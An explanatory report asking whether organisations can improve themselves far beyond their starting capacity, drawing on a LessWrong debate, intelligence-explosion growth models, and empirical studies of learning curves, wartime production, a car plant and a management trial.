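# Can an existing organisation improve itself far beyond its starting capacity?

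## Where does the question come from, and what would count as an answer?

An organisation is a group of people who coordinate their work towards some purpose, together with the tools and information technology they use. Companies, universities, armies and ministries are all organisations, and they change themselves constantly. They buy software, rewrite procedures, merge departments and hire people with skills they lacked. If such a change raises what the organisation can accomplish (its capacity), the organisation has improved itself. Self-improvement is recursive when one improvement makes the next easier, as when a software company writes a better tool for writing software. Nobody knows of an organisation that has kept making such gains, faster and faster, until its original capacity looked negligible. Whether one could is a matter for economics and organisation theory, but the question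 in this form comes from arguments about machines.

They started from the idea of an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a successor better than itself. Harris, summarising the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, writes that each round of self-improvement leaves the system better equipped for the next. The rounds repeat, perhaps very quickly, and at the end the system may be much smarter than the average human. People often call this "the singularity", a word they also use for a general speed-up of technology or the economy. An intelligence explosion is narrower, because it requires a system whose gains help it improve itself further.

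### The exchange on LessWrong

In December 2012 Sebastian Benthall, whose professional interests included collective intelligence, posted an argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many participants took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. He did not dispute the idea's logic, but he thought organisations were a more pressing problem of the same kind, because they were superhuman intelligences, probably unfriendly to humanity, and the world was already full of them. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it. He pointed out that economists already model organisations as having preferences, and that organisations are very good at achieving their aims. They also try to improve themselves by buying computing power, hiring analysts and paying for research into artificial intelligence.

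Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, had already objected to this in conversation with Benthall. He argued that a superhuman intelligence must match or beat humans at just about every skill they use to reach their goals, and no oil company can write good novels. He added that an organisation consists of humans, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that many organisations have warehouses of machines as well as human brains. The first answer is weaker because, as one commenter noticed, it would make a chess computer a superhuman intelligence. The second matters for the rest of this report, because an organisation that includes its machines can improve by improving them.

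The question comes from a remark by another commenter, Alex Mennen, who could not think of any way for an organisation to achieve recursive self-improvement without an AI. Mennen acknowledged that he might have missed one, but said the fact that "the corporate singularity hasn't happened" suggested that it was extremely difficult to bring about with the resources corporations had.

Benthall found this confusing. In his experience, organisations improved themselves recursively much of the time. A company that reorganises its own management, for example, applies organisation theory to itself. Elsewhere in the discussion he gave a more concrete example. Some software companies maintain their own issue tracker, the program developers use to record faults and divide up the work of fixing them. A better tracker helps the developers fix everything they work on, including the tracker. He added that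 one could even argue that the expansion of global capitalism was a corporate singularity.

Mennen conceded the point about wording, replying that "Organizations recursively self-improve all the time" and that the intended claim was only about self-improvement that takes an organisation past its starting point "by an extremely large margin". The question was now how much an organisation can improve, rather than whether its improvement is recursive.

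In that reply, Mennen wrote that there was an upper bound on how far organisations had been able to improve so far, and called this bound "catastrophic". This most likely means that the bound lies somewhere short of catastrophe, not that organisations had already reached a catastrophic level of power or that hitting the bound was a catastrophe for them. In later replies, Mennen wrote that nothing then in existence seemed close to powerful enough to be catastrophically dangerous, apart from states with nuclear weapons, and that organisations other than countries were far below that level.

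Mennen and Benthall also never settled how to treat AI. Mennen excluded any route that ran through an AI. But Benthall's definition of an organisation includes its information technology, so a company whose software began to improve itself explosively would count as an organisation improving explosively. On that definition, Mennen's exclusion rules out the most likely case.

### In what sense an organisation is already superhuman

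"Superhuman" covers several different abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects and does best at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

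Organisations come closest to the collective form. An article on AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. It calls such organisations collective intelligences but not superintelligences, because Bostrom reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any present human group. The article says organisations lack the other two forms, since no number of people could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second a move, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity in Einstein's place. The physicists are a thought experiment, and the chess example holds only for an organisation without computers, because an ordinary chess program can play superb chess at that speed. The examples still show where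 the human part of an organisation is slow.

Bostrom also says the collective form can be strengthened in two ways, by adding more intellects or by organising the existing ones better. A company that doubles its staff and its sales has added intellects. Only better organisation changes how the company works, and only that change has some chance of helping the company make further improvements.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers made a case related to Benthall's in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012). He treated corporations, along with unions, churches and governments, as intelligent agents in the textbook sense that they take in information about their surroundings and act on it to pursue goals. On his account, some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most of it is in the minds and skills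 of its members, including their knowledge of how things are done there. Some inference follows fixed business processes. The rest begins with one person's decision, which other members check against the corporation's goals and priorities before anyone acts.

Kuipers argued that a large corporation is an agent distinct from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. A corporation also has no fixed lifespan, so it can accumulate wealth for longer than any person. But he held that the corporation itself lacks consciousness, a conscience and imagination, which he defined as the ability to envision a situation that does not yet exist.

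A lack of imagination would matter a great deal here, since an organisation that wants to redesign itself has to picture a version of itself that does not exist. But Kuipers's argument that corporations lack it is shaky. He credits the corporation with knowledge that only its members hold, so presumably he should credit it with their imagination too. He also observed that the checks and balances inside a corporation do a good job of stopping even a founder or chief executive from substantially changing its priorities, which seems more telling. Such checks protect an organisation from bad changes, but they probably block some good ones too. His paper is about the rights and responsibilities of corporations, however, and contains no evidence on how fast they improve.

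### Three ways to measure capacity

How much an organisation has improved depends on whether capacity means total output, productivity (output per unit of input), or the speed at which the organisation is still improving. These measures can differ widely, as a hypothetical land-surveying firm shows.

| | At the start | Year 20 | Year 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 50 | 500 | 100 |
| Surveys completed that year (total output) | 50 | 1,000 | 300 |
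| Surveys per employee (output per unit of input) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Current yearly growth in surveys per employee (speed of further improvement) | 6% | 1% | 15% |

After twenty years the firm completes twenty times as many surveys as it did at the start, and its owners could fairly say that it has far exceeded its starting capacity. Most of that increase came from hiring. Each employee completes twice as many surveys as before, which is a respectable gain for two decades but far from an explosion. Improvement per employee is also slowing. At the initial rate, surveys per employee would double in about twelve years, but at the rate in year 20, doubling would take about seventy.

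Then the firm loses its largest client and dismisses four fifths of its staff. The hundred who remain write mapping software, and they use each version to help them write the next. By year 25 total output has fallen by 70%, while productivity is up by half and is rising faster than ever. Anyone who ranked the firm by size would have called year 20 its peak and year 25 a collapse, though year 25 is the only point in its history that looks at all like the start of a runaway process. (Whether it is one depends on whether the 15% itself keeps rising.)

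For an intelligence explosion, then, the speed of further improvement is the measure that counts. Bostrom wrote the relation as a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the reading group, gives as follows:

growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Suppose the surveying firm had ten times as many people working on its methods in year 20 as at the start. Surveys per employee were rising by 0.06 a year at the start and by 0.02 in year 20. Ten times the effort therefore produced a third of the gain, which means recalcitrance was 30 times as high.

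The fraction is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without assumptions about how its two terms will change. Bostrom thought that, for machines, optimization power would probably rise during the take-off and recalcitrance would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or medium take-off was likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one. The notes describe this as one of the most controversial arguments in the book, and their writer did not think it was sound.

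The participants on LessWrong switched between these measures without saying so. Mennen's "power", the kind that might threaten humanity, is closest to total output. Benthall's examples, reorganised management and a home-made issue tracker, concern the means of improvement. Neither said how large an improvement over the starting point would count as extreme.

Whatever the measure, the gain has to come from the organisation's own changes to its methods, tools, structure or staff. A company that strikes oil, or wins a monopoly from a friendly government, may become enormous without getting better at anything. A company that found a drug to sharpen its employees' thinking, or a much faster way for them to reject bad ideas, would be a better candidate if it then used that gain to find further improvements.

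### What the missing explosion can and cannot establish

"Organisations can't run away" may mean that none has done so yet. It may also mean that every organisation has a ceiling, a level of capacity it could never pass. Or it may mean that this ceiling is low, say within ten or a hundred times the organisation's starting capacity.

People move easily from one of these claims to another, but the evidence for each is very different. The claim that no organisation has exploded is about the past, and a single counterexample would overturn it. Every organisation almost certainly has a ceiling, because the matter and energy within anyone's reach are finite, but this is not very informative. Machines have the same kind of ceiling, and one a billion times above the starting point would leave room for any explosion anyone has feared. Only a low ceiling would rule out a corporate singularity, and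 the other two claims don't imply that the ceiling is low.

Tim Tyler, another participant in the discussion, pressed this point against Mennen. "There will always be some finite upper bound" on how far existing agents have improved so far, he wrote, whatever their prospects. He added that Google had improved quite a bit "since the chimpanzee-like era" and had not stopped. The joke depends on the starting date. Any modern company is a vast improvement on our ape-like ancestors, but whether it has improved vastly since its own founding depends on the measure.

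Mennen accepted the objection and argued instead that such growth is probably hard. If organisations could easily become much more powerful, and wanted to, they would already have done it. Nobody should therefore expect a sudden jump without a specific reason. Being entirely digital would be such a reason, since software is easy to modify, but organisations were not entirely digital. This argument is stronger than the bare observation that nothing has happened yet, but it doesn't establish a limit on how far organisations can improve. It depends on organisations having tried, and it no longer applies if conditions change, for instance if an organisation moves most of its work into software.

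The claim is more than the truism Tyler identified only if someone fixes the measure, the starting date and the margin before looking at the record. After that, how the gains change over time matters more than the total reached. Suppose two organisations both begin with a capacity of 100. One gains 100 in its first decade, 50 in its second and 25 in its third, and stands at 275. If its gains go on halving, it will never pass 300. The other gains 20, then 40, then 80, and stands at 240. It is behind after thirty years, but if its gains go on doubling, it will reach 400 ten years later and keep growing without limit. The difference is the size of each gain relative to the one before, which depends on how much further improvement each unit of improvement brings about (the multiplication factor).

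Even a clear run of shrinking gains can't support a forecast until we know why the gains shrank. If coordinating more people took up more and more of everyone's time, the next organisation that grows in the same way will probably see its gains shrink too. But a richer organisation might have kept improving if the gains shrank because the money ran out.

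## When does self-improvement compound, and when does it level off?

Call an organisation's first gain g, and write k for the multiplication factor, here the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before it. The second gain is then kg, the third is k²g, and so on. If k is below 1 the gains shrink, and they add up to

total gain = g / (1 − k)

Suppose an organisation's first gain is 10% of its starting capacity, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k is 0.5, it gains 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and levels off 20% above where it began. If k is 0.9, the gains add up to 100%, so it levels off at double its starting capacity. If k is 1, it gains another 10% in every round, and if k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. In both cases the total has no limit.

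| k | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 500% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 159% | about 11,600% | no limit |

As with the two organisations that both began at 100, the latest gains are more informative than the totals. In the tenth round, the organisation with k = 0.9 gains about 4%, and the one with k = 1.1 gains about 24%. The ceiling can still be high when k is below 1. If k were 0.999, a first gain of 10% would lead to roughly a hundredfold improvement.

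Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, borrowed k from nuclear physics in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). In a pile of uranium and graphite, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first such reactor in Chicago in 1942, they pulled out a control rod in stages. At each stage the radiation rose and levelled off, as it would have even with k at 0.9994. It kept climbing once k reached 1.0006.

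A pile with k below 1 levels off instead of dying out because a trickle of fresh neutrons keeps starting new chain reactions. Organisations also get fresh gains from outside, such as when they buy a new tool. If outside sources supply a 10% gain every round and k is 0.5, the organisation will eventually gain 20% every round for as long as the supply lasts. So an organisation can keep improving with k well below 1, but its pace depends on the outside supply.

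### Are companies below 1?

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter put k for corporations at "much less than 1" and suggested comparing the powers of 0.9 with the powers of 1.1. Another replied that some companies grow exponentially, as does the whole economy, at a few percent a year.

The commenter who made the claim gave no measurements from any company. The reply has a different weakness, which is that total output can grow without any improvement. A café chain that spends its profits on opening identical cafés can grow exponentially without getting better at running a café. The world economy is a better counterexample, since its output has grown faster than its population. But k can be below 1 inside every company and above 1 for all of them together if companies learn from each other's improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI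 research, derives this result for groups of AI developers.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses k to sort positions on machine intelligence. It examines returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself. A k below 1 gives a "fizzle", a k slightly above 1 gives a "combustion" like the growth of the world economy, and a k far above 1 gives an explosion.

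His argument for the fizzle is that many problems require exponentially more work for each equal step of progress, so an amount of work w yields only log(w) in progress. With w = 1,000, the first return is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that return to the original work and trying again yields about 6.915, and a third attempt raises the return by less than 0.00001.

Yudkowsky didn't think this pattern held everywhere. Exponentially more computing power had produced only linear gains in chess programs' ratings, but exponentially more investment had produced exponentially better computer chips. He concluded that no single growth rule covers every case, and that researchers should model what causes the returns in each instead of picking a favourite historical curve.

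### The growth law

A constant k is a strong assumption. Economists often use a more flexible law:

dA/dt = c A^r

Here A is capacity, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and c sets the overall pace. The returns exponent r determines how strongly that speed depends on current capacity. When capacity doubles, the speed of growth stays the same if r = 0, rises by 41% if r = 0.5, doubles if r = 1, and nearly triples if r = 1.5. The following figures start from A = 1 and set c to 1.

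| r | Capacity after 1 period | After 10 periods | Time for each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 11 | twice as long as the one before |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | 41% longer than the one before |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | always the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite from period 2 | 29% shorter than the one before |

Capacity becomes infinite in the last row because each doubling takes less time than the one before. The first takes 0.59 of a period, the next 0.41, the next 0.29, and the endless series fits into two periods. Real capacity can't become infinite in this way, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. Something missing from the model must limit growth before the two periods are over.

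With r = 0.5, capacity doesn't explode and its percentage growth keeps slowing, but it still reaches 100 after 18 periods and a million after about 2,000. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but doesn't set a ceiling. If an organisation's percentage growth has slowed, that is evidence about r, but it may not be evidence of a limit.

Capacity can grow without limit even when each gain is smaller than the last. With r = −1, it rises by 0.73 in the first period, 0.50 in the second and 0.41 in the third, and eventually passes any level you name. The formula for k doesn't apply here because it holds only if k is constant, and in this case the ratio of each gain to the last rises gradually towards 1.

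Even at r = 1, growth can be slow. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion" because the money takes about seventy years to double.

The value of r depends partly on whether improvement also increases the effort that goes into further improvement. Ord sets out a model, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, in which two things slow progress. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress, an effect captured by an exponent λ (at most 1). Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how much harder. With a fixed research staff, r = 1 − β, which is always below 1. If the research staff grows in proportion to capacity, r = 1 + λ −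 β.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. With a fixed staff, r is 0.5 and capacity reaches 36 after ten periods. With a workforce that grows in step with capacity, r is 1.25 and the equation gives infinite capacity at period four, though the ideas are equally difficult in both cases. Recent models of AI research include this effect, because AI that does research more efficiently amounts to a larger research workforce. A company has to find and pay for its extra researchers, so its growth depends heavily on whether money can buy enough of them.

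### A true ceiling

The simplest equation with a ceiling is dA/dt = c(L − A), where A is capacity and L is the ceiling. Growth is proportional to the remaining gap, so the organisation closes a fixed fraction of that gap in each period. If capacity starts at 1, the ceiling is 2 and the organisation closes a tenth of the gap each period, it gains 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081. These are the same gains as in the chain with k = 0.9.

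This kind of ceiling shows up early because the gains shrink from the start, but other kinds stay hidden for much longer. Ord describes the logistic curve, which begins as exponential growth and flattens as it nears its limit. At 1% of the limit, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no limit, and at half the limit it is half as fast. An organisation could therefore grow exponentially for decades without anyone being able to detect the ceiling from its records.

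An organisation that reaches such a ceiling may still be far below the best it could have been. Ord notes that a system may also stop improving because it strains under its own growing size or complexity.

### What "recursive" means

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over this word in 2008, before Benthall and Mennen did. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later turned the 2008 debate into a book.

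Yudkowsky defined recursion in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). A quantity that depends only on time can be written y = F(t). It becomes recursive when y determines its own growth rate, so that dy/dt = F(y).

Yudkowsky gave the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 of interest it pays each year. The man's past earnings raise his income only once. If he held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding would grow by 4% a year and pass $700,000 within fifty years. To tell a one-time gain from compounding growth, Yudkowsky proposed intervening in the system, for example by giving the man $10,000 and seeing whether his earning power rises as a result. He applied the same test to the chipmaker Intel by imagining its engineers with much faster or slower computers.

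The substitution can drastically change a growth curve. Suppose human researchers double computer speeds every 18 months. If the researchers were instead programs running on those computers, the first doubling would still take 18 months, but the second would take nine and the third four and a half. If this pattern continued, speeds would become infinite after three years.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that most systems would not take off like this, and added that with sublinear returns the recursive version would be slower than the original. The second claim isn't true in general. For example, the curve y = √t has steeply diminishing returns and reaches only 3.2 after ten periods. His substitution turns it into dy/dt = √y, the growth law with r = 0.5, which grows from 1 to 36 over the same ten periods.

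Hanson objected that "recursive" could mean either that growth accelerates or that factors form a loop in which each encourages the next. Under the first meaning, it is an open question whether any particular system is recursive. Under the second, it is an open question whether the loop accelerates, since some such loops don't. He also complained that Yudkowsky's model left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither, only the change from F(t) to F(y). Hanson answered that, in that case, nobody knew which AIs would behave that way.

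Hanson was right that a loop of mutual improvement can level off. For example, a firm's better tools might make its engineers more skilled, and more skilled engineers might build better tools. If a 10% improvement in tools raises skill by 6%, and that improves the tools by another 3%, then k for a full trip round the loop is 0.3. The tools end up about 14% better, and almost all of that gain arrives within three rounds. Benthall's issue tracker is certainly part of a loop like this, but whether the loop could greatly improve a company depends on its k, which nobody in the discussion estimated.

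### How long each round takes

Two chain reactions with the same k can grow at very different speeds. In Fermi's reactor, most neutrons emerged immediately, but about 0.6% came later from decaying by-products. The reaction needed these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, so it took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky notes that if the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

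If each round of improvement adds 10% to an organisation's current capacity, its capacity after a decade will be 2.6 times the starting level if a round takes a year, and more than 90,000 times the starting level if a round takes a month.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that the standard growth law hides its importance by treating improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain fed back instantly. If gains instead feed back once per period, with r = 1.5 again, capacity grows from 1 to 2 to 4.8 by period two, when the continuous law reached infinity. It passes 700 at period five and three million at period seven. That is still faster than any exponential, but capacity never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

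To reach infinity by a fixed date, a system would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord proves that a system gets there exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Large gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is unlimited, so the system doesn't reach infinity by any fixed date, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a gain of just 1/n in the nth round is enough.

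Ord thinks it very unlikely, even for AI, that the time each round of improvement takes can fall to zero. It seems even less likely for an organisation whose improvements have to wait for hiring, training or an annual budget. Once rounds can't get any shorter, a constant percentage gain per round produces ordinary exponential growth, and a constant absolute gain produces linear growth.

### What someone would have to measure

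For AI research, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a number, much like k, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify each other only if this number is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, making researchers more productive from the outset speeds up progress but doesn't change whether improvements amplify each other. A fast-improving laboratory could therefore be well below the threshold. The quantities to measure are the strength of the feedback, how well improvements carry over into the next system, the length of a development cycle, and how quickly progress gets harder.

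These carry over fairly well to organisations. In the earlier example, the surveying firm's staff used each version of their mapping software to help write the next. To estimate k for the firm, we would need to know how much of this year's gain came from last year's software, rather than from new hires, bought-in tools or ideas the staff would have had anyway. To help find out, the firm could give half its programmers the new version three months early and measure how much faster they improve the software than the rest do. It would also have to record how long each version took and how many hours of work each further 1% gain required.

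Companies have little reason to collect such figures. They record output, costs and staff numbers, which can be used to draw a learning curve. This shows how unit cost falls as total production grows, but not how improvement depends on earlier improvements. Discoveries also lack a common unit. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky observed that economists seldom count how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one, because every discovery is different. Readers pointed him to "endogenous growth" theory, which tries to explain where productivity growth comes from. Difficulty is also hard to measure, because records show only how fast people progressed, and that depends on both how hard the problems were and how much effort went into them.

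Whether improvement compounds also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. In the growth law, r is 0 when progress is measured in Elo and 1 when it is measured in odds. A company that scores its own performance can change its r just by changing how it scores.

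Even a good measurement of r would cover only the range of capacity the organisation has already passed through. Ord treats a value above 1 as weak evidence that growth will explode, and a value below 1 as weak evidence that it won't, because r may change later. He recommends also looking at how r has been changing and how much shorter the rounds could still become.

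## How far have organisations raised their own productivity?

Productivity is the best recorded of the three measures of capacity, because many factories have tracked their costs and output in detail. Much of the evidence comes from learning curves.

### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the graphs looked like straight lines. Every time the number of aircraft doubled, the average cost of all the aircraft built so far fell by a constant percentage (Ahern and Ritschel, 2025). Wright had little data. One of his series covered fewer than 150 aeroplanes and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. But later studies found the same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors.

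A common version of the rule applies to single units instead of averages:

cost of unit n = cost of the first unit × n^−b

The exponent b determines how steep the curve is. When b is about a third, each doubling of output cuts the unit cost to 80% of its previous level. This is why *An Airframe Production Function*, a study from the research institute RAND, treats the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" as the same thing. On such a curve, the unit cost of a product whose first unit costs $1,000 falls as follows.

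| Unit | Doublings of output | Cost of that unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $800 |
| 4 | 2 | $640 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $107 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | $11.53 |

The first ten doublings cut the cost about ninefold. The next ten cut it about ninefold again but require about a thousand times more output. If labour is the only cost and the workforce stays the same size, the second ninefold cut takes about 110 times as long as the first.

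The growth law dA/dt = c A^r describes this slowdown. On a learning curve, productivity A rises in proportion to n^b, where n is cumulative output, and a fixed workforce produces new units at a rate proportional to A. Together these give r = 2 − 1/b, which is about −1.1 for an 80% curve, so each doubling of productivity cuts the speed of further improvement by more than half. Productivity can keep rising without limit, but its growth is far from explosive. Explosive growth would require r above 1, and therefore b above 1, which means each doubling of cumulative output would have to cut unit cost by more than half.

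Measured learning curves are much flatter than that. Irwin and Klenow (1994) followed seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found that costs fell by an average of 20% per doubling. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives the same figure for solar panels. The Boston Consulting Group, which built its business on the idea, claimed in 1968 that costs consistently fell by 20 to 30% per doubling and that the decline "goes on in time without limit". Even if that were true, r would be at most about 0.06, and an explosion requires r to exceed 1.

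A company can avoid the slowdown by expanding. If its output doubles every year, its productivity rises by 25% a year on an 80% curve. But its workforce has to grow by 60% a year, and after two decades the company has to sell about a million times as many units as at the start, which few products have a large enough market for.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost comes from learning. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, accepts that the fall is among the best-documented regularities in economics. But only one of Wright's three proposed explanations is clearly organisational learning, and the other two fit economies of scale equally well. For example, a factory that spreads machine set-up time over more units has lower unit costs even if nobody has learned anything. Causation can also run the other way, since a product that gets cheaper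 for an unrelated reason will usually sell more.

Some of the learning comes from other firms. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip maker learned three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of another firm's. But the other firms together make many more units, so on these figures a firm with less than a quarter of the industry's output would learn more from them than from its own production.

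### Wartime ships and bombers

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. Labour productivity in the yards rose rapidly, which became a well-known example of learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) used wartime records from the National Archives to add new data on investment in physical capital and the quality of the ships. Including capital in the calculation changed the estimated rate of learning. Thompson also found that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality.

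Extra capital can account for much of a rise in output per hour. Suppose a shipyard cuts the labour needed for each ship to a third, while machinery per worker grows fivefold. Output per hour triples, but if machinery has a weight of 30% in production, the extra machines alone would have raised it by about 62%. Total factor productivity, which counts capital as well as labour, rises by only about 85%.

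Mishina could test rival explanations separately for the B-17 bomber. Boeing delivered the first five aircraft of the mass-produced version from its Plant No. 2 in Seattle in September 1941. These averaged 142,837 hours of direct labour per airframe, which is the aircraft without items such as engines and guns. By August 1944, 35 months later, the figure had fallen ninefold to 15,316 hours. The best-fitting learning curve drops by 28% with each doubling of cumulative output, though Mishina shows that the actual hours departed from it systematically.

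Extra equipment can't explain most of the fall in hours. Boeing added $17.4 million of fixed assets at the plant for the war effort. It had 69% of them in place by the end of 1941 and 96% a year later, but the hours kept falling until 1944. Boeing had equipped the plant to make 75 aircraft a month, and at its peak the plant made 362.

The workers hadn't become more skilled either. Many experienced men enlisted or became supervisors, and Boeing hired whoever was available. It employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, so most workers at the peak had held a factory job for only a year or two. The aircraft didn't become simpler, because the air force kept asking for more guns. Mishina found no reports of falling quality.

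The remaining explanation is the way Boeing organised production. The plant's head of tooling gave much of the credit to parts that fitted together without rework. The average time an aircraft spent in the building also fell, from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. This looks like self-improvement, although Boeing relied on government financing for much of the plant's expansion.

However, the ninefold gain applies only to labour. The government paid $242,200 for the first aircraft in the series and $144,824 for the last, a fall of 40%. The comparison isn't exact, because the price also reflects wages and profit, and the later aircraft were better. But most of the total cost was materials, and faster assembly doesn't make those cheaper. The costs an organisation doesn't reduce limit its overall gain. If labour makes up 40% of a product's cost, cutting labour to a ninth lowers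 the total by 36%, and eliminating it would lower the total by only 40%.

### A car plant's first year with a new model

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2012), Levitt, List and Syverson used far more detailed records than anyone had kept on the wartime factories. They studied a major carmaker that had redesigned one of its cars, rearranged the assembly line and put its workers into teams. The plant's computer system then logged faults at hundreds of points on the line for nearly 200,000 cars over one production year.

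At one carmaker, the average car had about 70 defects in the first weeks, about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 by the end of the year. Defects per car roughly halved with every tenfold increase in the total number of cars built. That total rose a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, so most of the improvement came early. The carmaker had installed the equipment beforehand and left it essentially unchanged all year, which rules out new machinery as the cause. Independent inspections of finished cars showed a similar fall, so the workers hadn't simply stopped reporting faults.

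Seven weeks in, the plant added a second shift. Its workers had spent one week watching the first shift, yet from the start they produced slightly fewer defects. Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of what the plant had learned was in its tools and procedures, and not only in the workers' heads. This is good news for self-improvement, because an organisation can keep such knowledge when people leave. (It may still fade. The plant appears to have lost 3 to 7% of its accumulated experience each week, though Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the loss in the shipyards may have been zero.)

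The knowledge carried over less well to new products. In December the plant began making a second version of the car, which started with far more defects than the first version had by then and took four weeks to catch up. A third version followed in March. In the last 12 weeks of the year it still averaged about 16 defects per car, against about 8 for the other two. Defects on the first version also rose by almost 30% while the plant was starting production of the third. For improvement to compound, what an organisation learns on one product has to help with the next. Here it seems to have helped somewhat, since the second version started with fewer defects than the first had at launch, but the plant still had to do much of the learning again.

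The sevenfold fall in defects is also a poor measure of productivity gains. Levitt and colleagues counted defects because changes in the line's speed often reflected demand or the holidays. A car with ten defects needs less repair than one with 70, but the same amount of steel.

The sevenfold gain was also measured from a poor starting point, just after a redesign. Defects had been much lower at the end of the previous model's run, after more than six years of production, and had barely changed during its final year. Much of the improvement therefore probably reversed a decline caused by the redesign. A plant could report a gain this large after every redesign without improving over the long term.

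A Swedish ironworks at Horndal, which Levitt and colleagues mention as an early example, avoids this problem. It had no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year, or about 35% in total.

### A trial of better management

None of these factories had a comparison group, so it's hard to say what would have happened without the changes. In *Does management matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues ran a randomised trial among large textile firms in India. Consultants gave a randomly chosen group of plants free help with their management practices. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, the control plants received only a diagnosis of their problems, and such plants typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily meetings about quality.

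In the plants that received the full help, productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant, more than the roughly $250,000 the consulting would have cost at the normal price. Bloom and colleagues conclude that firms hadn't already adopted the practices mainly because they lacked information. Competition hadn't driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because better firms were too short of managers' time to take over their business.

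The firms that received help opened more plants within three years. This raised their total output, but it isn't evidence that the 17% gain led to further gains in productivity.

The research team returned nine years after the experiment, and *Do Management Interventions Last?* reports that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. If better management had made further improvements easier, we might expect the plants to have added practices rather than lost them. This is only indirect evidence, since a plant could have replaced an old practice with a better one that the researchers weren't counting. However, managers and directors often blamed staff turnover and a lack of time for the dropped practices.

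### How far behind are ordinary factories?

Differences between factories in the same industry give another estimate of how far an organisation could raise its productivity. If one plant produces twice as much as another from the same inputs, the weaker plant could in principle double its productivity without inventing anything.

The economist Syverson compared American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found that the same ratio averaged more than five to one in China and India.

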